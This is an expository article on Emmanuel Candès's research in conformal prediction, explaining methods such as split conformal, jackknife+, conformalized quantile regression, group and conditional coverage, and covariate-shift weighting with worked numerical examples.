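# Emmanuel Candès's work on conformal inference for trustworthy machine learning

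## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and why did Candès take it up?

Conformal prediction, or conformal inference, is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of candidate answers. The set contains the true answer with a probability that the user picks beforehand, often 90%. For numerical answers, the set is usually an interval. For example, instead of predicting that a student will finish college with a grade average of 3.4, a university predicts a range from 3.0 to 3.8. This guarantee holds for any sample size, any distribution of the data, and even a poor model, though a poor model produces wide intervals. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues invented the method in the 1990s. Emmanuel Candès, a statistician and mathematician at Stanford University, began publishing on it in 2019 and made it a main line of his group's research.

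Candès was already famous for developing compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal, such as a medical scan, from very incomplete measurements, with Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics listed that work first among his achievements when he shared the 2026 Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences with Camillo De Lellis, and did not list conformal prediction. He is associate director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and according to the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Emmanuel Candès wins Shaw Prize in math* (2026), his research now focuses on the intersection of AI and statistics.

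### Film ratings and college grades

In his 2020 lecture *Conformal Prediction in 2020*, Candès contrasted current uses of machine learning with those of fifteen years earlier, when practitioners predicted film ratings and a wrong guess did little harm. By 2020, institutions were using machine learning in what he called sensitive applications. On one slide he wrote a predicted college grade average as "3.62 ± ?" and asked why prediction intervals are not more common. In the abstract for his May 2020 seminar, *Reliable predictions?*, he asked what guarantees come with a college applicant's predicted grade and how anyone knows that the prediction is not biased against certain groups.

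He gave a fuller version of the example to the mathematician Steven Strogatz in 2024, in Quanta Magazine's *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*. In it, a college predicts grades of 3.4 for two applicants, but the range that reflects the uncertainty is 2.9 to 3.9 for the first and 3.3 to 3.5 for the second. An admissions officer who sees only the 3.4s can't tell that the second prediction deserves much more weight.

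Statisticians used to get such ranges from the model itself. Since the days of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, they had worked with models simple enough to analyse, and could often work out how far off a prediction might be. Nobody can do the same for a deep neural network. Candès calls such algorithms black boxes, "so complex that they will resist analysis", and proposes treating their output as a statistical object without analysing how they work. One runs the model on cases whose answers are already known, records the errors, and analyses them with the ordinary tools of statistics.

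### The recipe and its proof

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, takes four steps.

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into two parts. Fit the model to one part and set the other aside as the calibration set.
2. Give every calibration example a conformity score, a number that measures how badly its true answer fits the model's prediction. For numerical answers the usual score is the absolute error.
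3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the share of errors one is willing to allow. With n calibration examples, sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For a new case, put into the prediction set every candidate answer whose score is at most q. With absolute errors, that is the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose the college has set aside the records of 99 former students and wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.1. Then (99+1) × 0.9 = 90, and q is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 0.4 grade points, an applicant with a prediction of 3.4 gets the interval from 3.0 to 3.8.

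The proof that the interval contains the true grade with 90% probability rests on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 99 former students and the new one is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it. Because none of the hundred students was used to fit the model, their scores are exchangeable too, so the new student's score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90/100. This happens exactly when the score is no larger than q, which is exactly when the interval contains the true grade.

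With these numbers, and no ties among the scores, the coverage is exactly 90%. Rounding can raise it slightly. With a hundredth calibration student, q would be the 91st smallest score and the coverage would be 91/101, or about 90.1%. In general, if no scores are tied, the coverage is between 1−α and 1−α+1/(n+1), which for n = 99 means between 90% and 91%. If the calibration set is too small, the interval becomes the whole number line. With eight students, for example, q would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which statisticians set to infinity.

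This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the data's distribution or the quality of the model. The model's quality affects the size of the prediction sets instead. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) give the extreme case in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If the scores are random noise, each prediction set is a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the promised coverage but useless. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal in practice. Absolute error gives every applicant the same ±0.4, so it cannot produce Candès's wide and narrow intervals around the same 3.4. That requires a score that accounts for how uncertain each case is, such as the one used in conformalized quantile regression, which his group introduced in 2019.

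Conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, but even that is doubtful in the college example. The college knows the grades only of students it admitted, who are hardly a random sample of applicants.

Using the model's errors on its own training data instead of a calibration set breaks the proof, because the model has been fitted to the training cases but not to the new one. The new error therefore tends to rank among the largest. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) simulated this in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, using least-squares regression on 100 training examples. Once the number of features reaches 100, the model fits the training data perfectly and every training error is zero. The intervals then have zero width and never contain the true value.

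The 90% is also an average in more than one sense. One is that it averages over new cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25, if they were right for enough of the older patients. Statisticians call this average "marginal coverage".

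The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky draw of 99 students can still give a q that is too small. Barber points out in *Distribution-free inference* that the coverage of split conformal prediction nevertheless stays close to its target with high probability. If the scores are continuous, the coverage after one calibration behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A college that calibrates once with 99 students may well end up with 87% or 93% coverage, though more calibration data would narrow the spread.

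### Getting by without a split

Splitting leaves less data to fit the model, because the calibration examples cannot be used for training. A model with less data usually makes larger errors, which widen the intervals. A small calibration set saves training data but makes q vary more. This tradeoff matters with two hundred examples but hardly matters with thousands.

The original method, which statisticians now call full conformal prediction, does not split the data. To decide whether a candidate answer y belongs in the prediction set, one adds the new case to the data as if y were its true answer, refits the model to all n+1 cases, and checks how the new case's error ranks among the others. If the error is not unusually large, y stays in the set, and one repeats the process for each candidate. When y is the true answer, all n+1 cases are exchangeable and the fitting procedure has treated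 them alike, so the rank argument applies again and the coverage is at least 1−α.

The procedure takes a lot of computing because it refits the model for every trial value of every new case. With a thousand applicants and a hundred possible grades, that means 100,000 fits. Shortcuts exist for a few methods, including linear regression, but retraining a large neural network 100,000 times to screen applicants is impractical.

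Candès worked out a compromise, the jackknife+, with Rina Foygel Barber of the University of Chicago, his former postdoc, and with Aaditya Ramdas and Ryan Tibshirani, both then at Carnegie Mellon University. It builds on the jackknife, a much older method that leaves out one example at a time, refits the model to the rest, and records the error on the example left out. Each error measures performance on unseen data, since the model did not train on the example it predicts. The ordinary jackknife then uses the typical size of these errors to set an interval around the prediction of a model fitted to all n examples.

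The jackknife usually works, but it can fail completely because its errors come from models trained on n−1 examples, while its prediction comes from a model trained on n. Barber and colleagues constructed an algorithm that is always less accurate with n examples than with n−1, and its jackknife intervals never contain the true value. That algorithm is artificial, but their simulation shows a milder failure in a more natural setting. When least squares has as many features as examples, the fit is very unstable, and jackknife intervals meant to cover 90% of new cases covered only about half.

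The jackknife+ uses the leave-one-out models for the prediction too. The model fitted without example i is μ₋ᵢ, and its error on that example is Rᵢ. For a new case x, the method computes n lower values, μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, and n upper values, μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. The interval runs from the ⌊α(n+1)⌋-th smallest lower value (rounding down) to the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest upper value. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, these are the 10th smallest lower value and the 90th smallest upper value. If the models all agree about x, the result is close to the ordinary jackknife interval. If they disagree, the spread in their predictions also affects the interval. In the unstable simulation, this brought coverage back to 90% with slightly wider intervals.

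For a 90% target, the four could prove only that the jackknife+ has at least 80% coverage, or 1−2α in general. The factor of two comes from a counting argument. Suppose we have 99 examples and the new case with its true answer, a hundred cases in all. For every pair, we fit a model to the other 98 and call the case with the larger error the winner. The interval can miss the truth only if the new case wins at least 90 of its 99 comparisons. Let s be the number of cases that win that often. Each of them loses at most 9 times. They are compared with one another s(s−1)/2 times, and every comparison has a loser, so s(s−1)/2 ≤ 9s and s is at most 19. By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be one of these, so the chance of a miss is at most 19%, just under the 2α bound of 20%.

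No better proof could remove the factor of two, since the same paper contains contrived cases whose coverage comes arbitrarily close to 1−2α as n grows. But the four also tried the method on ordinary data about crime rates, blog comments and use of medical services, with 200 training examples each time and with ridge regression, random forests and neural networks as models. Coverage was extremely close to 90% throughout, while split conformal intervals were sometimes much wider. There is a theoretical reason for this coverage, which is provably near 1−α if leaving out one example rarely changes a prediction by much. Someone who needs a proven 90% without relying on such stability can run the jackknife+ at α = 0.05 and accept wider intervals.

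The table shows the comparison by Barber and colleagues, which includes two more variants. The jackknife-minmax uses the most extreme leave-one-out predictions, and CV+ leaves out one of K blocks of data at a time instead of a single example.

| Method | Proven coverage | Usual coverage | Model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on training data | none | below 1−α | 1 |
| Split conformal | 1−α | about 1−α | 1 |
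| Jackknife | none | about 1−α, lower if the fit is unstable | n+1 |
| Jackknife+ | 1−2α | about 1−α | n |
| Jackknife-minmax | 1−α | above 1−α | n |
| CV+ | slightly under 1−2α | 1−α or a little more | K |
| Full conformal | 1−α | about 1−α, higher if the model overfits | new cases × trial values |

Splitting also gives some assurance about the coverage that results from a particular training set, an advantage not shown in the table. Barber notes that the guarantees for full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ hold only on average over training sets.

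### Who did what

Candès did not develop any of the basic theory, and he is careful to say so. In his Padua talk *Conformal Prediction in 2022* (Candès, 2022), he sorted the field into pioneers, evangelists and collaborators, with Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and Harris Papadopoulos as the pioneers. Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early version in 1998. Papadopoulos, Kostas Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman published the split method in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the standard book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005.

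For years few statisticians paid attention to conformal prediction. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman at Carnegie Mellon changed this by promoting it. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) remarked that the split method "seems to have been overlooked". They proved that conformal intervals do not substantially over-cover either, and released free software. Tibshirani, one of the paper's five authors, directly links the Carnegie Mellon work to Candès.

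Candès's first papers on conformal prediction date from the spring of 2019, all written with Barber, Ramdas and Tibshirani. Ramdas (2020), in *Assumption-free prediction intervals for black-box regression algorithms*, calls the four of them the "BaCaRaTi group". The earliest paper, from March, is about the method's inability to guarantee the same coverage for every individual. A paper on covariate shift, where new cases have different features from the calibration data, followed in April, and one on the jackknife+ in May. Candès did much of his later work on the subject with his students and postdocs, among them Yaniv Romano, Matteo Sesia, Isaac Gibbs and John Cherian.

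In an April 2022 lecture at Rutgers University, Candès (2022) presented the programme as a handful of questions: how to make predictions tighter, what to do when data are scarce, whether one can predict how an untreated patient would have responded to treatment, what guarantees remain when the data are not exchangeable, and how to make sure that models apply to people equitably. In Padua that September, he spoke of thousands of papers a year and of conformal predictions "in production at major tech companies". He did not name the companies, but he showed The Washington Post's election-night forecasts, which used a variant of his group's methods.

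### Statistics and policy

Candès also makes an ethical argument, most clearly in his 2020 slides, where he lists the duty to convey uncertainty under the heading "Data ethics 101". A long interval is honest because it shows the user that the model cannot predict the case precisely. He also wants to "decouple the statistical problem from the policy problem", so that the analyst reports what the data support and someone else decides whom to admit or treat. The analyst's job, he wrote, is "to empower the user, not to play God". He acknowledged that this goes somewhat against current thinking on algorithmic fairness, where researchers often build a fairness rule into the model or its decisions.

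The position is attractive, and conformal prediction suits it well, since the method gives a range and leaves the decision open. The separation is not complete, however, because someone has to choose α, and a hospital and a film site should not choose the same value. Someone also has to decide whether the 90% should hold across all applicants or within each group, which is partly a judgement about what the college owes to whom. Candès grants in the same slides that data analysis is not neutral, and with Romano, Barber and Chiara Sabatti he proposed equalized coverage, which requires the same 90% for every group.

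## How far can the guarantee be made to fit groups and individuals?

A 90% guarantee averaged over everyone allows much lower coverage for some people. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the gap in American medical data. They took 15,656 people from a 2016 government survey, 9,640 of them non-white and 6,016 white, and trained a neural network to predict each person's use of medical care, scored from doctor's appointments, hospital visits and so on. Split conformal prediction, with separate margins for errors above and below the prediction, then gave everyone an interval of the same length. Over 40 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the true score for 90% of people overall, but for 92.0% of the non-white people and only 87.1% of the white people.

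This happened because the network made larger errors on white people, so an interval sized for the whole population was too short for them and longer than necessary for everyone else.

### Calibrating each group separately

Equalized coverage fixes this by running the calibration step within each group. To find q for a white patient, the method uses only the white patients in the calibration set. The new patient is exchangeable with them, so the rank argument applies within the group and coverage there is at least 1−α. The model can still be trained on data from all groups.

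On the medical data, coverage became 90.4% for non-white people and 90.2% for white people. The average interval length, which had been 2.91 for both groups, fell to 2.74 for non-white people and rose to 3.15 for white people. These lengths are on a logarithmic scale, where 2.91 means the top of the range is about 18 times the bottom, so even the shorter intervals are very wide. Training a separate network for each group made the intervals slightly longer, probably because each network had less data.

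Romano and colleagues argue that unequal interval lengths, even if they seem unfair, are real information about the model, and that hiding the difference would be worse. A user who sees long intervals for one group can collect more data on it or look for better features. That is a good reason to show the difference, but it doesn't protect the group in the meantime, since an admissions officer who dislikes uncertainty may still prefer applicants from the group with short intervals.

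The method also requires each person's group membership, which the law sometimes forbids decision makers to use. The paper's counterexample comes from criminal justice, where women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overestimates women's risk, which is why Wisconsin has adopted sex-specific tools. Small groups are also a problem, because the interval becomes infinite when a group has too few calibration members.

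Coverage can also be equal between groups but unequal within them. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) gives an example in which a method for equalized coverage covered about 65% of men with low incomes but only 55% of women with low incomes. The paper proposes equalizing coverage among people who have the same true outcome, but finds that the two aims cannot both be met perfectly. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgment about which is fairer, which statistics does not settle.

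### Intervals that adapt to the case

Even with these separate calibrations, everyone in a group gets an interval of the same length. Conformalized quantile regression (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) lets the length vary from person to person. It replaces the single prediction with two estimated quantiles, which for a 90% target are usually the values that 5% and 95% of similar people fall below.

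Standard machine learning models can estimate quantiles if the penalty for errors is changed. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 for every unit by which an estimate is too low and 0.05 for every unit by which it is too high. Because the penalty for being too low is 19 times as large, the best estimate is one that only 5% of the answers exceed. Statisticians call this penalty the pinball loss.

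The range between the two estimates adapts to each case, but it has no finite-sample guarantee. Calibration supplies one. If the estimated quantiles at x are l(x) and u(x), the conformity score of an answer y is

max{ l(x) − y, y − u(x) }.

This score is the distance from y to the nearer end of the range, positive if y is outside the range and negative if it is inside. One finds q from the calibration scores as usual, and the final interval runs from l(x) − q to u(x) + q. Every range widens if the original ranges were too narrow, because q is then positive, and shrinks if they were too wide, because q is then negative.

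This can produce the two intervals that Candès described to Strogatz. Suppose the quantile model gives one applicant a range of 2.95 to 3.85 and another a range of 3.35 to 3.45, and q is 0.05. Their intervals are then 2.9 to 3.9 and 3.3 to 3.5.

Romano and colleagues compared ten methods on eleven public datasets, on subjects including medical spending, bike rentals, crime rates and the strength of concrete. They split each dataset at random 20 times. The table shows average interval lengths for a 90% target, with the answers in each dataset first divided by their average size.

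| Method | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, absolute errors | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Split conformal, errors divided by estimated spread | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Quantile regression without calibration | 2.23 | 1.49 |

All the conformal methods covered very close to 90%. Without calibration, the random forest covered 92.6% and the neural network 88.5%. The new method had the shortest intervals of the conformal methods on ten of the eleven datasets.

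The second row of the table is an older attempt at adaptive intervals. It fits one model to the answers and another to the size of the first model's errors, then scales each interval by the predicted error. The second model learns from errors on the training data, which a large neural network can reduce almost to zero, so those errors are a poor guide to how the network will do on new cases. Quantile regression avoids this problem because it estimates the ends of the range directly. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested it against a rival way of calibrating quantiles and found that it typically gave tighter intervals. They proved both methods asymptotically efficient under extra assumptions.

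A better score can also narrow the gap between groups. On the medical data, conformalized quantile regression covered 90.5% of non-white people and 89.4% of white people without calibrating the groups separately. But this is only one dataset, and the guarantee is still marginal. The same q applies to everyone, so if the quantile model's intervals are too narrow for some kinds of patients, calibration may not correct them.

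### Sets of labels

Some models predict a label, such as which handwritten digit an image shows, instead of a numerical quantity. A simple conformal method builds the prediction set from every label whose estimated probability is above a fixed threshold. It uses the same threshold for easy and hard images, although a clear image may have one label near 100% and a blurred image may have all ten labels near 10%.

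In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) instead rank the labels from most to least probable and add up their probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The running total is 0.6 before that label and 0.9 after it, and the conformity score is a random number between the two. Calibration on many such scores gives a threshold τ. For a new case, the method adds labels to the set in order until the total reaches τ. If τ is 0.8 and the probabilities are the same as before, the first label is always in the set and the second is included with probability 2/3, because 0.8 is two thirds of the way from 0.6 to 0.9. The random step prevents the overcoverage that would come from always including the last label.

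If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, τ would be about 0.9 and every image would have 90% coverage. When they are wrong, calibration adjusts τ so that coverage is still 90% on average across images.

To see how uneven the coverage was, the three looked for the slice of the feature space with the lowest coverage, among slices containing at least 10% of the cases. They searched on one part of the test data and measured coverage on the rest, so that a slice that looked bad by chance would not bias the result. On simulated data, two older methods fell well short of 90% in the worst slice even when they had the true probabilities, while the new method reached 90%. It also reached 90% on data about proteins in mice and, with a neural network, on handwritten digits. With a random forest, however, every method fell short on the digits, apparently because the forest estimated the probabilities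 poorly. Adaptive scores thus bring coverage closer to 90% for each kind of case only if the model is good, a condition the guarantee was supposed to remove.

### Why no method can promise 90% to every individual

A patient would like conditional coverage, which means a 90% chance that the interval is right for people with exactly her features. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when the features are continuous.

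The reason is that the calibration data almost never contain anyone exactly like her. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by about 10 points in most patients, but by 80 in the very few who are almost identical to her. The data will nearly always look the same as if those few responded like everyone else, so a method will produce the same interval in either case. To be right 90% of the time when the response is 80, the interval must include 80 at least 90% of the time, even if her response is ordinary. The same argument applies to 800 and any other number, so the expected length of the interval is infinite. One method that satisfies the guarantee returns every possible number 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

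Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, one that requires coverage of at least 1−α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to build ordinary conformal intervals with marginal coverage of 1−αδ. If α and δ are both 0.1, the marginal coverage is 99%, so the intervals miss at most 1% of the population. Even if all those misses fall in one subgroup that makes up 10% of the population, they are at most a tenth of that subgroup, so its coverage is at least 90%.

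The crude way turns out to be nearly the best possible. Let L(p) be the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage p when one knows the true distribution. For continuous features, any method that keeps the promise has an average length of at least

min over c from 0 to 1 of [(1−α)/(1−cα)] × L(1−cαδ).

Setting c = 1 gives the crude method, and smaller values of c give a variant that sometimes returns an empty set. If the errors are normal with the same spread for everyone, and α = δ = 0.1, the minimum is at c = 1. The intervals must then be as long as 99% intervals, about 57% longer than 90% ones.

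The proof relies on no two people having identical features when the features are continuous. No finite dataset can rule out that some complicated combination of features picks out exactly the 10% of people whose answers are most extreme given their features. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every subgroup must therefore produce intervals that contain even these people's answers 90% of the time.

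Such a subgroup has no sensible description, and few patients would ask for that kind of protection. The solution is to restrict the guarantee to a limited list of subgroups. Barber and colleagues also gave a method for this. For each new case, it finds the interval needed for each listed subgroup that contains the case, then uses the longest. They proved that the method works for any list, and that its intervals are close to the best of their type if the list is simple enough for the amount of data. But it can take too much computing, and using the longest interval can push coverage far above the target.

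### Choosing which averages to guarantee

A more practical answer came from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They begin by restating conditional coverage. Let C(X) be the prediction set for a person with features X and true answer Y, and let the indicator 1{Y ∈ C(X)} be 1 if the set contains the answer and 0 if not. Exact conditional coverage of 1−α is equivalent to

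E[ f(X) × ( 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α) ) ] = 0 for every function f.

The function f gives each person a weight in the average. The condition cannot be met for every function, so the three researchers require it only for a class of functions that the user chooses.

If the class contains only constants, everyone has the same weight and the condition becomes ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, only women count and the condition becomes 90% coverage among women. A class built from several such indicators gives coverage in each of those groups, even if they overlap, whereas separate calibration works only if each person belongs to one group. With ten yes-or-no attributes, separate calibration would need 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty, while the new method needs only 20 indicators, one for each value of each attribute. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because coverage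 among women and among people over 65 does not ensure coverage among women over 65 unless the user adds that group to the class.

The method replaces the single threshold q with a function of the features, drawn from the chosen class. It fits this function to the calibration scores with the pinball loss. As in full conformal prediction, the fit includes the new case with a trial answer, and that answer stays in the prediction set if its score is no larger than the fitted threshold. If the class contains only constant functions, the method is exactly split conformal prediction.

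The guarantee holds because the fitted threshold minimises the pinball loss. Shifting the threshold slightly in the direction of any f in the class cannot reduce the loss, so the sum of f(Xᵢ) × (1{case i covered} − (1−α)) over all n+1 cases is zero, apart from cases exactly on the threshold. Since the new case enters the fit in the same way as the others, the expected value of this term for the new case is also zero.

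Coverage within each group is at least 1−α. With continuous scores, it is also at most 1−α plus the number of groups divided by the product of n+1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration examples. For a 90% target, 20 groups, 9,999 calibration examples and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, coverage is between 90% and 92%. With 999 examples, the upper limit would exceed 100% and so would not constrain coverage. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% at any sample size.

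Gibbs and colleagues tested this on data about violent crime in American communities, using 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. They chose a class that weights communities by the percentage of residents who are Black, white, Hispanic or Asian. Split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage only on the overall average, while the new method also reached it under all four weightings. The new method also improved coverage in communities with an especially high share of one group, although the class had no indicators for those communities. For features outside the guarantee, the method could be used to estimate the shortfall in coverage, and its estimates correctly showed that coverage was too low in communities with many older residents.

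A second experiment used microscope images of cells, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Small differences between laboratory runs made split conformal coverage very uneven. A user may not know which run a new image came from, so the three trained a model to estimate the run from the image and used its estimates as the features. The resulting prediction sets had good coverage across all the runs and cell types.

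In a further test on the crime data, the new method provided these guarantees while keeping most of the intervals about as long as they were without it. But a larger class of functions needs more data, and in simulations the intervals grew longer with each irrelevant feature added. At the extreme, when the class has as many dimensions as there are cases, the threshold can fit every score perfectly and the prediction set becomes the whole number line.

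Gibbs and colleagues' method requires less computation than testing every trial answer would. A higher trial score is never easier to accept than a lower one, so the method only has to find the highest acceptable score. This takes one fit to the calibration data and a quick update for each new case. The method therefore doesn't need a grid of trial answers. Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, object that full conformal prediction would have to test infinitely many answers, and that testing only a grid of them loses the exact guarantee.

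Researchers are still looking for better compromises. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès gives only approximate guarantees for very rich classes of functions. They propose limiting how unevenly the misses are spread. Their main version squares the miss rate around each kind of case, averages the squares and takes the square root. The result is 10% for a method that misses 10% of every kind of case, but about 32% for one that misses everyone in one tenth of the population and nobody else, although both have 90% marginal coverage. Lee and Ren can keep this number below a chosen α for any distribution and sample size, and in their experiments the sets were not unnecessarily large when ordinary conformal prediction already worked well. The guarantee still concerns an average, so with a limit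 of 10%, a method could miss every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, provided it missed nobody else.

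## What happens when new cases differ from the calibration data?

All the guarantees so far assume exchangeability, and Candès used the 2020 US presidential election to show how much they depend on it. The task was to take the counties that had already reported and predict how much a party's vote had changed since 2016 in the remaining counties, using features such as age, income and education. In his Padua talk, Candès drew 1,200 of 3,076 counties at random and used them to predict the other 1,876. A random draw makes the counties exchangeable, and the 90% intervals contained the true result for 88.3% to 90.2% of the test counties across three draws and two kinds of model.

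On election night, eastern counties tend to report before western ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, simulated this by using the 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the remaining 1,957. The prediction intervals' coverage fell to 74.3% with linear regression and 78.2% with quantile regression. An analyst with only the eastern results would not have noticed the problem, because the intervals would have worked well on other eastern counties.

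### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes only the features change. Candès gives the example of a diagnostic model trained on American patients and used on French ones. The French patients may be older, but if people with the same features are equally likely to be ill in both countries, the difference is only a covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that one can restore the guarantee by giving each calibration case the weight

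w(x) = (density of x among new cases) / (density of x among calibration cases).

Suppose half of the American calibration patients are over 60, but 80% of the French patients are, and the two populations differ in no other way. Each older patient then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each younger one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. To find q, one sorts the scores as before but adds up weights instead of counting cases, stopping when the sum reaches 90% of the total. The total includes the new patient's weight, and her score is set to infinity because its true value is unknown. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

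The proof needs only a small change. If we know the scores of the 99 calibration patients and the new patient, but not which score is hers, then under exchangeability each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be hers. Under covariate shift, the probability is proportional to the weight, so any older patient's score is four times as likely to be hers as any younger patient's. Since the scores up to q carry at least 90% of the weight, the probability that hers is among them is at least 90%.

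Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, resampling the test cases to create a shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary split conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%.

Analysts usually have to estimate the weights. They can train a classifier to distinguish new cases from calibration cases, which requires the features of the new cases but not their answers. If the classifier gives a case a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1−p). In the airfoil test, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage. But these data had only five features, and one of the classifiers, a random forest, still sometimes estimated p as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers had to keep p between 0.01 and 0.99. The weights are much harder to estimate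 for data with many features, such as images, and *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) proposes a regularised method for such data.

Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. By a common rule, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², so a hundred American patients, half of them over 60, count as about 74. In the airfoil test, coverage varied more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies a related question, the coverage that a particular training set gives. If a new patient's type is so rare in the calibration set that her own weight is more than 10% of the total, q is infinite and her interval is the whole number line.

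These weights correct for one shift. The method of Gibbs and colleagues can handle many at once because it guarantees coverage for a chosen class of weighted averages. Weighting people by a non-negative function f is equivalent to moving to a population in which each kind of person is more or less common in proportion to f. The guarantee therefore holds under every shift in the class, and the user doesn't need to know which one will occur.

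### How would an untreated patient have responded?

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, used weighted conformal prediction to estimate how a patient who did not receive a treatment would have responded to it. The average effect is not enough to determine this. In their example, a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse may look good on average.

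We observe the outcome under treatment only in treated patients, who often differ from untreated ones. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with features x receives the treatment. In *What Can Conformal Inference Offer to Statistics?*, Lei weights each treated patient by (1−e(x))/e(x), which is proportional to the density of such patients among the untreated divided by their density among the treated. A treated patient with e(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with e(x) = 0.2 gets a weight of 4 because such patients are underrepresented among the treated. Conformalized quantile regression with these weights produces an interval for an untreated patient's outcome under treatment. Subtracting her actual outcome from both ends gives an interval for the effect the treatment would have had on her.

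In a randomised trial, the researchers set e, each patient's probability of treatment, so the guarantee holds for any sample size as long as patients follow their assignments. Otherwise, researchers must estimate e. Lei and Candès proved that errors in the weights reduce coverage by no more than half their average size, when the weights are scaled to average 1. For example, if the weights are off by 0.1 on average, a 90% interval has at least 85% coverage.

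Accurate quantile estimates provide a second protection. If they are right, 90% of patients of every kind have a score of zero or less, so q is close to zero whatever the weights. As the data grow, coverage approaches at least 90% if the estimates of either e or the quantiles are accurate. If both are poor, coverage may fall short. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors avoided giving a drug to frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, more data would not fix the intervals.

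Lei and Candès compared their method with three others in simulations of 1,000 patients, with 10 or 100 features, of which only two affected the average response. They set a 95% target and varied whether the features were correlated and whether the outcomes were equally noisy for everyone. Their method, with e estimated from the data, had almost exactly 95% coverage of individual effects in all eight scenarios. When the noise was the same for everyone, Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that averages many small decision trees, had equally good coverage and the shortest intervals. When the noise varied, its coverage was too low, especially with correlated features.

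The other two methods, Causal Forest and X-learner, had low coverage. They are designed to estimate the average effect among patients with the same features, but they covered even that average poorly here. The simulation was favourable to weighting in one respect, since every patient's probability of treatment was between 25% and 50%, which kept the true weights from becoming extreme.

### Adjusting as the answers arrive

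In a stock market, the relation between features and answers can change too, in ways nobody can specify beforehand. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do not try to model the shift. Their method makes a prediction, waits for the true answer, and then changes the miscoverage level it uses for the next prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target, αₜ is the level in use at step t, errₜ is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 if not, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and the paper's γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss offsets nine hits, so the level stays steady only if about one set in ten misses.

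The guarantee follows from the fact that αₜ cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps shows that the miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1−α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

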